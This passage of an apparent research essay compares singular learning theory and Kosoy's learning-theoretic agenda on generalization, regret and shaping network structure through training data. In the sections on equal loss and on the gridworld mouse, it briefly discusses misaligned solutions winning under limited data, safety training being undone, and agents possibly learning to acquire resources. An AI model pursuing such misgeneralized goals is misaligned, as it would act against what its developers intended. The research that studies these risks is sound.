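The result follows from the free energy formula. Watanabe shows that the expected error on the next data point equals the expected rise in free energy from adding that point, minus the part due to randomness in the data. Adding the point raises the term λ log n by λ log(n + 1) − λ log n, which is close to λ/n.

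In a regular model with d parameters, λ is d/2, so the expected error is d/(2n), the classical value cited in *Asymptotic Bayesian Generalization Error in Latent Dirichlet Allocation and Stochastic Matrix Factorization* (2017). A neural network with λ = 50 therefore has the same expected error as a regular model with 100 parameters, even if the network has a million. The formula shows why such large models can predict well, although statisticians used to expect them to predict badly.

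The theorem assumes that the data points are independent draws from one fixed distribution and that the new case comes from the same distribution. The parameters must lie in a bounded region, and the average loss must be an *analytic* function of them, meaning that near any point it equals a power series. Watanabe also assumes that the excess loss varies little between data points when its average is small. According to *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion* (2010), these conditions ordinarily hold if the truth is realizable by the model or regular for it, but the error may behave differently if the condition on variation fails. If the conditions hold but no parameter setting matches the truth, the error approaches the gap between the truth and the best setting, and the learner loses λ/n in addition to that gap.

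It is harder to say how large n must be. In the earlier network with two solutions, A has an excess loss of 0.01 and λ = 10, while B has no excess loss and λ = 50. A learner confined to the region around A would have an expected error of about 0.01 + 10/n, and one confined to the region around B would have an expected error of about 50/n.

| Data points n | Error with A | Error with B | Solution with more posterior weight |
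|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.020 | 0.050 | A |
| 4,000 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 | A |
| 10,000 | 0.011 | 0.005 | A |
| 42,600 | 0.0102 | 0.0012 | about equal |
| 100,000 | 0.0101 | 0.0005 | B |

B predicts better from 4,000 data points onwards, but the learner keeps favouring A until about 42,600 because free energy adds up the errors on all the data so far, and B's later advantage has to offset its larger early errors. At 10,000 data points, λ/n with B's λ gives an error of 0.005, but the learner's real error is about 0.011 because it is still using A. Watanabe makes the same point about whole models, where the one with the lowest free energy does not always have the lowest generalization error. So even within singular learning theory, the solution that the inductive bias favours may not be the one that generalizes best.

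Wang and Yang (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory*, try to bound error without assuming unlimited data. They point out that most earlier results keep the number of parameters fixed while the data grow, and so don't directly apply to models with more parameters than data points. Their bounds hold for finite n and apply to the average error over a *Gibbs posterior*, which weights parameters by how well they do on any chosen loss. The bounds depend on an integral much like the evidence, whose logarithm grows roughly as λ log n, so the error bound scales roughly as (λ log n)/n. At n = 10,000, that is about nine times λ/n, ignoring constants. For ReLU networks, a common type, the method gives much tighter bounds than classical theory. But Wang and Yang still assume independent data from one distribution, and a learner that averages over a posterior instead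 of following gradient descent.

### Skalse's objection

In late 2023 Joar Skalse, who had worked on generalization in neural networks before moving to other alignment problems, argued that singular learning theory does not explain why networks generalize. The argument runs as follows:

1. Only generalization from limited data needs explaining. With unlimited data, classical theory already guarantees good predictions from any learner that fits its data as well as possible, provided that its hypothesis class is not infinitely flexible.
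2. A large network can fit its training data in many ways, most of which would predict badly. Engineers can usually train a network to give correct labels on the training images and random labels on the test images, so the bad solutions are available to it.
3. Networks nevertheless tend to find solutions that predict well, so they must have a bias towards simple functions.
4. Singular learning theory shows that a Bayesian learner ends up favouring solutions with low λ.
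5. A low λ does not have to mean a simple function. It depends on how the model turns parameters into functions.
6. The theory therefore explains generalization only with the further assumption that low λ and simplicity go together in neural networks.

To support the fifth step, Skalse describes a Bayesian learner with 15 parameters that fits polynomials of the form

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅.

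The functions 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ all fit the only data point, (1, 1). Most people would call the constant function f(x) = 1 the simplest. Skalse says x⁴ has the lowest λ, because around it the parameters can move in more directions without changing the function. For x⁴, the last five parameters only have to multiply to zero, which they do if any one of them is zero. For the constant function, they have to multiply to exactly 1. This learner would therefore be biased towards the more complicated function.

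Skalse's claim about λ is not quite right. If the data distribution covers enough values of x to tell the curves apart, λ is 5/2 for all five functions. Each function fixes five coefficients, and each coefficient contributes 1/2, even if it is a product whose true value is zero. The slope model with a true slope of 0 has λ = 1/2 for the same reason. The functions differ only in the multiplicity m, which is 11 for x⁴ and 7 for the constant. So more of the parameter space lies near x⁴, but this affects only the smaller log log n term of the free energy.

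The simpler model f(x) = a·x⁴ + b³ has the property Skalse wanted. It equals x⁴ when a = 1 and b = 0. Near that point, the excess loss rises as the square of the error in a but only as the sixth power of b, so λ = 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3. The model equals the constant function 1 when a = 0 and b = 1. There the excess loss rises as the square of the error in each parameter, so λ = 1. The fifth step of the argument, that a model can have a lower λ at x⁴ than at the constant, is therefore correct.

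### What Murfet and Skalse agreed on

Murfet was unsure which function in the original example had the lower λ, but agreed that someone could build a model like this. He replied that Skalse was thinking of something like Kolmogorov complexity, which does not depend on the network. But λ measures how much information it takes to make an almost correct parameter setting slightly more accurate within a given model. Murfet thinks the two are related but different. Skalse answered that this was the point of the example.

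Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, objected to Skalse's further claim that the theory ignores how a model maps parameters to functions. λ depends on this mapping, the prior and the data distribution, and the polynomial example works only because λ depends on the mapping. Foré found λ/n a very satisfying answer for Bayesian learning, and suggested that deep learning researchers want to know about other things, such as finite samples and gradient descent.

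Other defenders called the example pathological, because every parameter setting in it has the same kinds of symmetry, whereas a neural network gains extra freedom when it represents something simple. If the data come from a network with three neurons and the learner has four, the learner can switch the spare neuron off and vary some of its weights freely, or split one neuron's contribution between two in any proportion. Data from a four-neuron network would leave no such freedom. A network therefore tends to have a lower λ on data that a smaller network could have produced.

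This is a good argument that λ tracks one kind of simplicity in neural networks. Skalse replied that it still has to assume that small networks are a good match for the processes that produce real data. That may well be true, but it does not follow from Watanabe's theorem.

Murfet then split the puzzle into two questions. The first is how a model with so many parameters can generalize at all. He thinks singular learning theory comes close to answering this, apart from open questions about finite data, gradient descent and the condition on variation. The second is why neural networks in particular generalize well on natural data. He said the existing results are "far from resolving" it, and Skalse replied that this was exactly the criticism.

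By the end, Skalse accepted that Watanabe's theorems are correct and non-trivial, that the polynomial example is contrived, and that low λ almost certainly correlates with simplicity in neural networks. Skalse also expected the theory to help with sudden changes during training. Murfet granted that introductory writing on singular learning theory had led some readers to think it explained more than it does, and said he valued the theory more for understanding phase transitions and emerging structure than for resolving the generalization puzzle. They also agreed that the theory turns the question of why networks have low error into the question of why λ and a few related quantities are low on natural data. This is progress, since researchers can at least try to estimate λ, but nobody has answered the new question.

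They still disagreed about the limit of unlimited data. Skalse expects theorems about this limit to be weaker versions of what classical theory already provides. This seems too harsh, because classical bounds for large networks are usually far looser than the errors engineers observe, whereas λ/n gives the size of the error rather than just an upper bound. Murfet thinks only experiments can show whether the formulas work with realistic amounts of data. He cited the toy model of superposition, where the free energy formula worked well with relatively little data. But the example with A and B shows that a learner can still be far from the limit with 10,000 data points, and a real network has many more than two solutions.

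Skalse also doubted that the points where valleys of low loss cross would matter as much in real networks. For the loss min(|x|, |y|), which is zero on both axes, a random walk would spend little time near the crossing. The theorem doesn't apply to this loss because its kinks make it non-analytic, and ReLU networks have kinks too.

### Equal loss and different behaviour

All of this concerns data from the same source as the training data. Suppose the temperature program predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the two thermometer readings. In training both thermometers always show the correct temperature, so any weights that add up to 1 give perfect predictions. The excess loss is proportional to (w₁ + w₂ − 1)², so λ = 1/2 at every solution, and with 10,000 data points the expected error is 0.00005.

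Then the second thermometer breaks and shows 0 degrees in a room at 20 degrees. A program with weights (1, 0) still predicts 20, one with (0, 1) predicts 0, and one with (½, ½) predicts 10. More training data from before the failure would not have helped, because that data only requires the weights to add up to 1. λ is the same for all three programs, so it can't be used to predict the difference either.

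The essay *The RLCT =λ first-order term for in-distribution generalization error* describes the same gap in the general theory. Basic singular learning theory treats all parameter settings that remain plausible after training as one hypothesis, even though some of them may behave completely differently on other inputs. The essay suggests checking whether two settings produce the same internal representations on the training data, as well as the same outputs. This might work for the thermometers if the program computed w₁x₁ and w₂x₂ in separate units before adding them.

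*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, including Murfet, 2025) bases a case for alignment research on this possibility. It argues that most alignment techniques work by changing the training data, for example by fine-tuning a model on examples of good behaviour or rewarding it for answers that people prefer. But the data do not determine which of many low-loss solutions the network will reach, and these solutions can use different internal methods. Two networks may therefore perform equally well in training but behave differently in new conditions. If so, developers cannot tell them apart with tests that resemble the training data, and need to understand the internal structure that produces the behaviour.

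The thermometer example proves that equal loss is compatible with very different behaviour. It does not prove that this often happens in large networks, or that researchers could predict it from internal structure. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues present the link between structure and generalization as a position, not a theorem. They support it with studies that found recognizable algorithms inside trained networks, and with evidence that a little further training can undo safety training. They acknowledge that nobody knows much about which internal structures survive which changes in the data, but they worry that the structures behind alignment may be more fragile than those behind a model's core abilities.

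Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also argue that training can go wrong even when the data single out the intended behaviour. If B is the intended solution and A is a cruder, misaligned one, a Bayesian learner prefers A until it has about 42,600 data points. This argument does use singular learning theory, but only to predict which solution the learner favours, not what that solution will do under new conditions.

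The evidence that real training behaves this way comes from small transformers that learned linear regression from examples in their input. Training first approached a solution with a lower estimated λ that works on new problems, and later moved to one with a higher estimated λ that had memorized the training problems. The simpler solution generalized better here, so a preference for low λ can help or harm depending on what the simple solution does.

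### Kosoy's case for guarantees in each environment

An agent's actions affect what data it sees, which complicates generalization. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues list this as a challenge for their approach, whereas Kosoy starts from it. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* explains that AIXI is optimal on average over its prior, but Kosoy wants a *frequentist guarantee*, meaning that the agent should approach the best possible behaviour in every environment of a stated class.

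The difference can be large. Suppose an agent considers 1,000 environments equally likely. If it earns all the available reward in 999 of them and none in the last, it averages 99.9% of the maximum. That average doesn't help people who live in the last environment, and Kosoy observes that we see only one universe.

Another of Kosoy's reasons rests on her definition of learning, by which an agent has learned a fact when it behaves optimally given that fact. A guarantee for each environment therefore shows which facts an agent can learn and how much data it needs. Developers who expect an AI system to learn human values, for example, need to know that it will get enough information to do so in a practical amount of time, and an average over environments does not provide that assurance.

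Kosoy also notes that evolution selected people for an environment where they gathered berries and ran from lions, yet they turned out to be reasonably good at writing code and designing rockets. She takes this as a hint that some guarantee of this kind is a basic property of intelligent agents.

It is only a hint, because there is one human species and people have partly shaped their modern environment to suit their abilities. But it does show how her question differs from the one about the thermometers. Engineers learned to build rockets by testing designs, seeing many fail and trying again. A regret bound describes this sort of success, in which the agent may do badly at first as long as it gets feedback and improves. A network that developers train once and then deploy may have to behave well immediately, without anyone telling it that conditions have changed.

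Infra-Bayesian agents can cope with some distribution shifts. For example, an agent might have two partial hypotheses, one that the first thermometer is always right and one that the second is. Each hypothesis allows the other thermometer to give any reading. If the second thermometer breaks, the hypothesis about the first is still true, so the regret bound still holds. An agent that had been relying on the second thermometer would make some errors, then reject that hypothesis and switch to the first, but only if it eventually learned the real temperature or received a reward that depended on it. Even with the regret bound, it could overheat the building before it switched.

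No agent can have such a guarantee for every conceivable environment. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* calls irreversible mistakes a big open question for both kinds of theory. Kosoy adds that these mistakes are especially hard to avoid around other agents, because other agents remember what happened. The engineers in the rocket example could learn from explosions because they could build another rocket. It is less clear what an agent should be guaranteed when it can permanently lose someone's trust.

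Kosoy, however, worries about how today's methods handle distribution shift. In her interview with Petillo, she argued that protection against dangerous AI will require systems that model the world and make long-term plans better than people can. Training a language model to imitate people provides no examples of such planning, so the model would have to generalize far outside its training distribution. She called it "extremely unclear" whether existing algorithms could do that without losing alignment. She also pointed out that complicated concepts take more data to learn, and human values are very complicated.

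Her doubt about imitation is hard to test on current systems, because developers now also train them by reinforcement learning, which can go beyond anything in the human examples. So a system's ability to plan better than people do may be weak evidence of how far imitation extends. The doubt about alignment is separate, since a system could still plan well under new conditions but lose the behaviour its developers wanted.

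### Is there a common meaning?

Kosoy doubts that imitation will generalize, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues warn that models with equal training performance can have learned different algorithms. Here both use generalization to mean what a system will do outside its training distribution. UK AISI has the same concern when it describes models that do well on their training loss but act unsafely in a different setting.

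The two programmes' theorems are about different things, and a result from one usually cannot replace a result from the other. They are most closely related when a learner only makes predictions and its data are drawn independently from a distribution its model can represent. If the learner's loss is added up over every step, its expected total relative to the true distribution is the sum of the generalization errors, which grows as λ log n. With λ = 50, this is about 460 after 10,000 data points. This total is a form of regret, and λ/n is the regret on the next step.

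Watanabe's formula, λ/n, describes how one model behaves on one distribution as the data grow, while a regret bound has to hold for every environment in a class and after any number of steps. The formula no longer applies once actions have consequences or the data source changes. Both programmes use "generalization" to mean good performance on cases a system has not seen, and both are concerned with unfamiliar cases, but their main proven results cover different ones.

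## Regret as a landscape and regret as a guarantee

Watanabe's formula for generalization error applies to learners that only make predictions. In a paper last revised in November 2026, Elliott and colleagues extend singular learning theory to reinforcement learning, where actions have consequences. They measure a policy by its regret, and Kosoy and her co-authors state their guarantees in terms of the same quantity. The paper is therefore the best test of whether the two theories use regret for the same purpose.

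### The regret of one setting of the weights

A policy network takes in what the agent observes and gives a probability to each action. Its weights, written w, determine the policy, and in a given environment the policy determines the average reward per episode, R(w). The regret of w is

G(w) = R_max − R(w),

where R_max is the highest average reward that any setting of the weights can reach. If the best setting earns 0.9 per episode and another earns 0.7, the second has a regret of 0.2. Every point in weight space has a regret, just as it has a loss in supervised learning, so G forms a landscape with a learning coefficient λ at the bottom of each valley.

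A Bayesian learner also needs a rule for updating on rewards, which are not probabilities. Elliott and colleagues borrow one from control theory, in which probability falls exponentially with cost. The cost of an episode is V* − r, where r is the reward it earned and V* is the best expected reward from the same starting position. After n episodes, the *generalized posterior* gives w a weight proportional to

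φ(w) · e^(−nβG_n(w)).

Here φ is the prior, β is a positive constant and G_n(w) is an estimate of G(w) from the recorded episodes. If two policies are equally likely under the prior and their estimated regrets differ by 0.02, then with β = 1 and 1,000 episodes the policy with lower estimated regret gets nearly 500 million times the weight of the other.

Policies other than w may have produced the recorded episodes, so the estimate has to correct for this. If the recording policy had a 10% chance of choosing the actions in an episode and w would have had a 30% chance, that episode counts three times. The correction uses only the two policies' action probabilities, so the learner does not need to know how the environment works.

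The main theorem gives the free energy of a small region around a local minimum w₀ of the regret:

F = nG_n(w₀) + λ log n + lower-order terms.

This is Watanabe's formula with regret in place of loss, so the posterior trades regret against complexity.

### A mouse, a grid and some cheese

The theorem describes an idealized learner, so Elliott and colleagues tested whether ordinary training behaves similarly. They trained a network to steer a mouse to cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. The mouse moves up, down, left or right, and earns a reward only when it reaches the cheese. In the main runs, each step of delay cuts the reward by 2%, so arriving on step 10 earns 0.83 and arriving on step 20 earns 0.68.

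In 40% of these episodes the cheese is always in the top-left corner, and in the other 60% it is equally likely to be in any cell. (A caption in the paper gives the first figure as about a third, but the stated setting implies 40%.) The mouse starts in a random cell. There are only 14,520 states, so Elliott and colleagues could calculate the regret exactly instead of estimating it.

They trained 25 networks from different random starts with REINFORCE, a basic method that makes actions more likely when reward follows them. Training went through long plateaus with abrupt changes between them:

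| Phase | What the mouse does | Mean estimate of λ | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability, wherever it is | 28 | 6 |
| 2 | Takes a shortest path to the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it can | 126 | 47 |
| 3 | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

Regret dropped at each transition while the estimate of λ jumped, the same "opposing staircases" that Chen and colleagues had found in their toy model. Of the 25 runs, 23 passed through all three phases. Researchers had already seen stagewise learning in deep reinforcement learning, so the rise in λ is the more specific prediction.

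Several checks support this. The overall size of the weights rose steadily throughout training rather than in steps, so λ was not just a measure of weight size. Nor was λ a linear function of the regret. If it were, λ would change by the same amount per unit of regret at both transitions, and a test on the 23 runs rejected this (p ≈ 0.0001). The software assigned a network to a phase when its policy came within a chosen distance of the ideal policy for that phase. Over a range of smaller distances, the time between phases 2 and 3 changed by less than 25%, though the time between phases 1 and 2 changed by up to 43%.

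In another check, relevant to generalization, Elliott and colleagues re-estimated λ using only episodes with the cheese in the corner, where phases 2 and 3 both have zero regret. The estimate still often spiked or changed direction when the network moved between them. In the thermometer example, λ was the same for programs that would behave differently after a failure, but here it sometimes reflected a change in behaviour that did not affect regret on the same episodes. However, these estimates were much noisier, so they are not yet a reliable warning.

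Elliott and colleagues also varied how often the cheese was in the corner and the penalty for delay, with 14 or 15 runs at each of 12 settings. When the penalty was smaller, networks took longer to move from phase 1 to phase 2. This fits the theory, because a slow route then has less regret. But networks also took longer when the cheese was in the corner less often, even though Elliott and colleagues expected this to increase the incentive to leave phase 1. At some settings the networks skipped phase 2.

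The plateaus could also have a more ordinary explanation. REINFORCE learns only from actions the network takes, and a mouse in phase 2 almost never moves right or down. It may stay in that phase because it gets little evidence that those moves would help, regardless of what a Bayesian learner would prefer. The experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

The formula also may not apply to phase 1, because it requires a local minimum of the regret. A mouse against the left wall wastes half its moves, so going up even slightly more often there would lower the regret. Phase 1 is a local minimum only if no small change in the weights can make the mouse do this.

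### Why a worse policy can win

Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 98% of episodes, and ignore any penalty for delay. A policy that always goes to the corner gets a reward of 1 in those episodes and, for simplicity, 0 in the rest, so its regret is 0.02. A policy that finds the cheese wherever it is has zero regret. Let λ be 30 for the corner policy and 130 for the cheese policy, with β = 1.

After 10,000 episodes, the free energies are about 476 for the corner policy and 1,197 for the cheese policy, so the posterior strongly favours the corner policy. The free energies become equal when 0.02n = 100 log n, at about n = 54,500. By then the learner has data from about 1,090 episodes in which going to the corner fails. If the cheese were elsewhere in only 0.2% of episodes, the free energies would become equal at about n = 671,000.

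Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues warn that a simpler, misaligned solution can prevail while data are limited, and Elliott and colleagues extend this warning to agents. They note that any existing theoretical guarantees of alignment assume that training comes close enough to an optimal policy, which is safe. If the run they show had stopped at about checkpoint 2,000, the mouse would have been heading for the corner instead of the cheese. They also suggest, though the gridworld provides no evidence for it, that an agent trained in many environments might learn a general habit of acquiring resources, because that is simpler than a separate policy for each environment.

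The theory does not predict when the switch will happen in real training. Multiplying every reward by 10 leaves the best policy unchanged but multiplies the regret by 10. In the 98% example, the switch would then come at about 4,170 episodes instead of 54,500. The experiments used Adam, an optimiser that divides each step by the typical size of recent gradients, so rescaling the rewards would hardly affect actual training. To predict the timing, researchers would have to find out which β matches a given training method.

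### Two quantities called regret

Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, measure regret against the guaranteed reward, as Appel and Kosoy do:

R_T = T · V* − expected total reward.

Here V* is the reward per round that the true hypothesis guarantees, whatever an adversary does within its limits. This definition differs from G(w) in almost every part:

| | Elliott and colleagues | Kosoy and Pathak |
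|---|---|---|
| What varies | The network's weights | The true hypothesis and the adversary's choices |
| What stays fixed | The environment | The learning algorithm |
| Benchmark | The best policy the network can express | The best reward the true hypothesis guarantees |
| What the total covers | One episode under one policy | All T rounds, including mistakes made while learning |
| What the theorem gives | Where the posterior concentrates as data accumulate | A limit on regret for every hypothesis in the class |
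| Good news | Training produces the policies the theory predicts | Regret per round shrinks towards zero |

The same behaviour can therefore score well by one definition and badly by the other. Suppose the best action earns 0.8 per round, the agent keeps choosing one that earns 0.6, and the true hypothesis guarantees only 0.5. The agent's regret per round is then 0.2 against the best policy and −0.1 against the guarantee.

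The final value of G(w) describes only the final weights, so it leaves out earlier losses. Suppose a learner spends 600 episodes on a policy with a regret of 0.1 per episode and the next 400 on an optimal policy. At the end G(w) is 0, but the learner has lost 60 in total compared with an agent that acted optimally from the start. In a fixed environment, this total is the sum of G(w) over the weights used in each episode, which is the simplest link between the two quantities.

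The biggest difference is in what counts as success. If a learner settles on the corner policy when Elliott and colleagues predict it will, their prediction has succeeded, even though the mouse often misses the cheese. Kosoy wants a theorem that rules out lasting failure. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, she interprets regret, averaged over a prior, that grows more slowly than T as a sign that the agent eventually learns everything it needs for its goal.

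### An optimal policy and a true hypothesis

Elliott and colleagues assume that the network can express an optimal policy. This resembles realizability, the assumption that the true environment is among the learner's hypotheses, but neither assumption implies the other.

If an agent is rewarded for pressing a green button, a small network can express the optimal policy, which is to press it, even if behind the button is a factory far too complicated for any network to simulate. The rules of chess, by contrast, fit on a page, so a learner could easily have the true environment among its hypotheses, but a small network may be unable to express perfect play.

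The learner in the generalized posterior has a prior over the weights of policies and no hypotheses about the environment. Assuming an optimal policy therefore avoids Kosoy's objection that no agent can contain an exact model of its world, but does not answer her question of what an agent can be sure of achieving with a partial model.

The benchmark R_max is closer to *agnostic* learning, in which the learner assumes nothing about the environment and only tries to match the best policy in a given class. Kosoy and Pathak do not take this approach because regret in the bandit version grows with the square root of the number of policies, and there are impossibility results for infinite classes. For a class of 2^100 policies, one for each setting of 100 on-off switches, the square root is about 10^15.

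The theorem also needs a stronger condition, that an optimal policy almost always gets the optimal return. This holds in the gridworld because the result of every move is certain. If the floor were slippery, an optimal mouse would sometimes arrive earlier than average and sometimes later, and the condition would fail. Elliott and colleagues can relax it slightly, but they say going further will require new techniques. Their proof also requires the network's output to vary analytically with its weights, and the output of the ReLU network in the experiment does not.

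### What a regret bound would still need

Agent theorists might want to use this result because λ might replace the policy count that makes agnostic bounds useless for large classes. For a rough calculation, suppose a learner draws new weights from the generalized posterior before each episode. Once the posterior has settled around an optimal policy, the average regret after n episodes is about λ/n when β = 1. As with prediction errors, this adds up to about λ log T over T episodes, or 1,500 for λ = 130 and T = 100,000. The total depends on the geometry around the solution, not on how many policies the network can express.

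A late switch would not violate such a bound. The corner policy loses about 1,090 in total before the switch at 54,500 episodes. When it fails a tenth as often, the switch comes about twelve times later, at 671,000 episodes, but the total loss by then is only about 1,340. This is less reassuring for alignment, because a bound of 10√T would allow a loss of about 8,200 over that period, so an agent could satisfy it while pursuing the wrong goal the whole time.

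But the calculation is not a proof, because the theorem does not cover a learner that gathers its own data. Elliott and colleagues take the sequence of policies that generates the data as given, and they assume that episodes are independent and that the policies converge to one that is not optimal. Such a learner chooses each policy based on earlier episodes, and it should approach an optimal policy. The posterior also uses V*, the best expected reward from each starting position. Researchers can calculate V* for a small grid, but an agent in an unfamiliar environment would have to learn it.

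Like λ/n, the free energy formula describes a single environment in the limit of unlimited data. Averaging over the generalized posterior does not extend it to a class of environments, because that posterior averages over weights in a single environment. For averages over environments, *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* explains that if a prior gives nonzero probability to every environment in a countable class, the average regret goes to zero exactly when the regret goes to zero in each environment.

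Infra-Bayesian bounds must also hold when the environment changes in response to the agent. Appel and Kosoy give the example of a household robot among people whose behaviour depends in hard-to-predict ways on how the robot has treated them. An episode recorded last month may then be poor evidence of what the same policy would earn today, and the estimate G_n(w) no longer measures the policy's current performance.

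Finally, a regret bound is useful only if an algorithm that achieves it can run in practice. Kosoy's 2024 bound for imprecise bandits had no such algorithm, but Kosoy and Pathak have since found a polynomial-time algorithm for a special case, with regret that grows roughly as √T. This case requires that the actions and the outcomes each form a ball, that the reward is linear, and that each hypothesis consists of linear equations for the average outcome. Kosoy and Pathak also prove that several small extensions of this case are NP-hard.

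No comparable algorithm exists for the generalized posterior of a deep network. Elliott and colleagues leave open how that posterior relates to the policies that gradient descent finds. Until that is known, a regret bound proved for their idealized learner would not apply to the networks they trained.

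## Describing systems and designing them

Singular learning theory mainly describes systems, while the learning-theoretic agenda mainly aims to design them. This difference could help explain why the two programmes use regret so differently, but it does not fit every part of either programme. Murfet and a colleague have used singular learning theory to change what networks learn, and Kosoy's agenda includes a theory for recognising agents that already exist.

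### Norms, descriptions and constructions

A *descriptive* theory describes how something behaves, a *normative* theory sets a standard for how it should behave, and a *constructive* theory gives a method for building something that meets a standard. In decision theory, the same mathematics can be a good standard for how agents should choose even if it doesn't accurately describe how they do choose.

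In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, the normative question is what criteria an agent's beliefs, desires and preferences should satisfy. The standard answer is expected utility theory. The agent gives each outcome a value, multiplies it by the outcome's probability, adds up the results and picks the option with the highest total. In 1953 Maurice Allais described two choices that cause trouble for this theory:

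| | Option 1 | Option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | $1 million for certain | 10% chance of $5 million, 89% chance of $1 million, 1% chance of nothing |
| Second choice | 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing | 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing |

Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second. No set of values can produce this pattern. Let $0 be worth 0, $1 million be worth 1 and $5 million be worth v. Preferring the certain million in the first choice requires 1 > 0.1v + 0.89, so v is below 1.1. Preferring the 10% chance of $5 million in the second requires 0.1v > 0.11, so v is above 1.1.

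Slovic and Tversky found this pattern in 17 of 29 people in 1974. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017), expected utility still has wide support as a norm, but researchers no longer generally accept it as a description. The choices of those 17 people are evidence against the description, but they are evidence against the norm only if the people would stand by them after seeing the contradiction.

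People can know a norm without knowing how to meet it. In *Descriptive, Normative, and Prescriptive Interactions in Decision Making*, Bell, Raiffa and Tversky therefore add *prescriptive* analysis, which helps real people decide better. Suppose Mr Johnson cannot choose between A and C because they differ in too many ways. An adviser invents an option B such that Johnson comfortably prefers A to B and B to C. If Johnson also accepts that preferences should be consistent, he has a reason to choose A. Bell and colleagues warn that a clever adviser might be able to invent an option D that leads him to C instead.

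For machines, this advice takes the form of a design. AIXI defines ideal behaviour but does not provide a design, since no computer can produce that behaviour. Kosoy's work on imprecise bandits comes closer, but so far engineers could build something from only one special case of it.

*Normative vs Descriptive Models of Agency*, a 2023 essay on agent foundations, classes infra-Bayesianism as normative, meaning that it aims to work out how to build an ideal agent in principle. The essay contrasts this with descriptive work, which tries to understand "the agents we run into in the wild". Singular learning theory seems descriptive by this division, since its researchers study already trained networks.

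Watanabe's theorems are about a perfect Bayesian learner, which many statisticians treat as a norm. Murfet and others use this learner as an approximate description of training by gradient descent. Economists do something similar. Bell and colleagues point out that economic models usually assume people maximize utility, but that most economists who use them do not intend to advise anyone. They want a first approximation of how an economy behaves, and they hope the results will be more robust than the assumption. Likewise, only measurements can show whether the learning coefficient λ is useful for networks that do not learn by Bayes' rule.

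### From a wanted structure to training data

Interpretability researchers start with a trained network and work out its internal structure. In *Patterning*, published in January 2026, George Wang and Murfet instead start with the structure they want and calculate what training data would produce it.

They first need numbers that describe the structure. One such number, μ, is the average rise in loss when the sampler perturbs only a single *attention head*, a component that moves information between positions in a text. Next they measure the susceptibility χ, which is how each of these numbers responds to a small change in the data. They can estimate χ without retraining the network, from how the head's contribution to the loss varies with the loss on a given piece of text across the samples.

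For small changes, the relationship is linear:

dμ = χ · dh.

Here dh is the change in the mix of training data, dμ is the resulting change in the structural numbers, and χ is a table with a row for each number and a column for each kind of data. To get from a wanted change back to the data, Wang and Murfet invert the table:

dh = χ⁺ · dμ(wanted).

The *pseudoinverse* χ⁺ gives the smallest change in the data that produces the desired effect, or comes as close to it as possible.

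Suppose that 1% more recipes would raise the number for head 1 by 2 and the number for head 2 by 1, while 1% more poems would raise both by 1. A developer could then raise the number for head 1 by 1 and leave the number for head 2 unchanged by adding 1% more recipes and removing 1% of the poems. The added recipes change the two numbers by +2 and +1, and the removed poems change each by −1.

The equation also shows that this will not work if every kind of text moves both heads by the same amount, because no mix of data could then change one without the other. If their responses differed only very slightly, changing one alone would require a very large change in the data, but the linear relationship holds only for small changes.

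### Growing and suppressing a circuit

Wang and Murfet first tried this on a language model with 3 million parameters, two layers and 16 attention heads. Models like this usually develop an *induction circuit*, which continues a repeated phrase. If "the cat" has appeared earlier, the circuit helps the model predict "cat" when "the" appears again. Some heads in the first layer record which word came before each word, and *induction heads* in the second layer use this information to copy the earlier continuation.

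Earlier work had shown that one pattern in the table of susceptibilities, its second principal component, connects this circuit with repeated phrases in the data. Since the target was a single known pattern, the equation had a simple solution, which was to change the weight of the tokens (words or pieces of words) that score strongly on that pattern. Wang and Murfet trained four models at each of four weights:

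| Weight of the high-scoring tokens in training | Induction heads |
|---|---|
| 0 | Almost none formed |
| 1 (ordinary training) | Usually one, sometimes two |
| 2 | Formed earlier than in ordinary training |
| 4 | Formed earlier, and often three |

A weight of 0 removes the strongest examples of repetition from training, so it is unsurprising that the models did not learn to use repetition. It is more interesting that Wang and Murfet found the tokens from the susceptibilities of a model that had already learned the skill, without writing a rule for detecting repeated phrases. They still had to know in advance which pattern belonged to the circuit.

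Suppressing the circuit also had side effects, changing how the heads responded to parts of words, word endings, numbers and opening brackets. This matters for alignment because a developer who removes one unwanted structure would want to know what else has changed.

### Choosing between two algorithms

The other main experiment more directly addresses the worry that networks with equal training performance may behave differently later. Small transformers had to decide whether a string of brackets is correctly nested, as (()) is and (())) is not. The training data left out all strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order, such as ))((. Two rules, Nested and Equal-Count, therefore give the right answer on every training example. Nested checks the order of the brackets, while Equal-Count only compares the totals.

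The Nested rule rejects the withheld strings, and the Equal-Count rule accepts them. A network that has learned Nested has an accuracy near 1 on these strings, and one that has learned Equal-Count has an accuracy near 0.

By the free energy formula, a Bayesian learner's choice between two solutions that fit equally well depends mainly on λ. With 10,000 data points, raising one solution's λ by 1/2 would divide its odds by 100. Wang and Murfet therefore looked for training strings that would raise the λ of one solution more than that of the other. If the two solutions' susceptibilities are uncorrelated and equal in overall size, the equation simplifies, and each string's change in weight should be proportional to

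χ(Equal-Count) − χ(Nested).

Strings with a high value should favour Nested, and strings with a low value should favour Equal-Count. Using 30 trained networks, Wang and Murfet found two recognizable types of string with large differences. "Almost nested" strings, which would be correct without two extra closing brackets at the end, seemed hard for Nested. "Almost equal" strings, which have two brackets too many of one kind and tend to have their closing brackets too early, seemed hard for Equal-Count. Both rules reject both types, so adding them gives the network no evidence about which rule is right.

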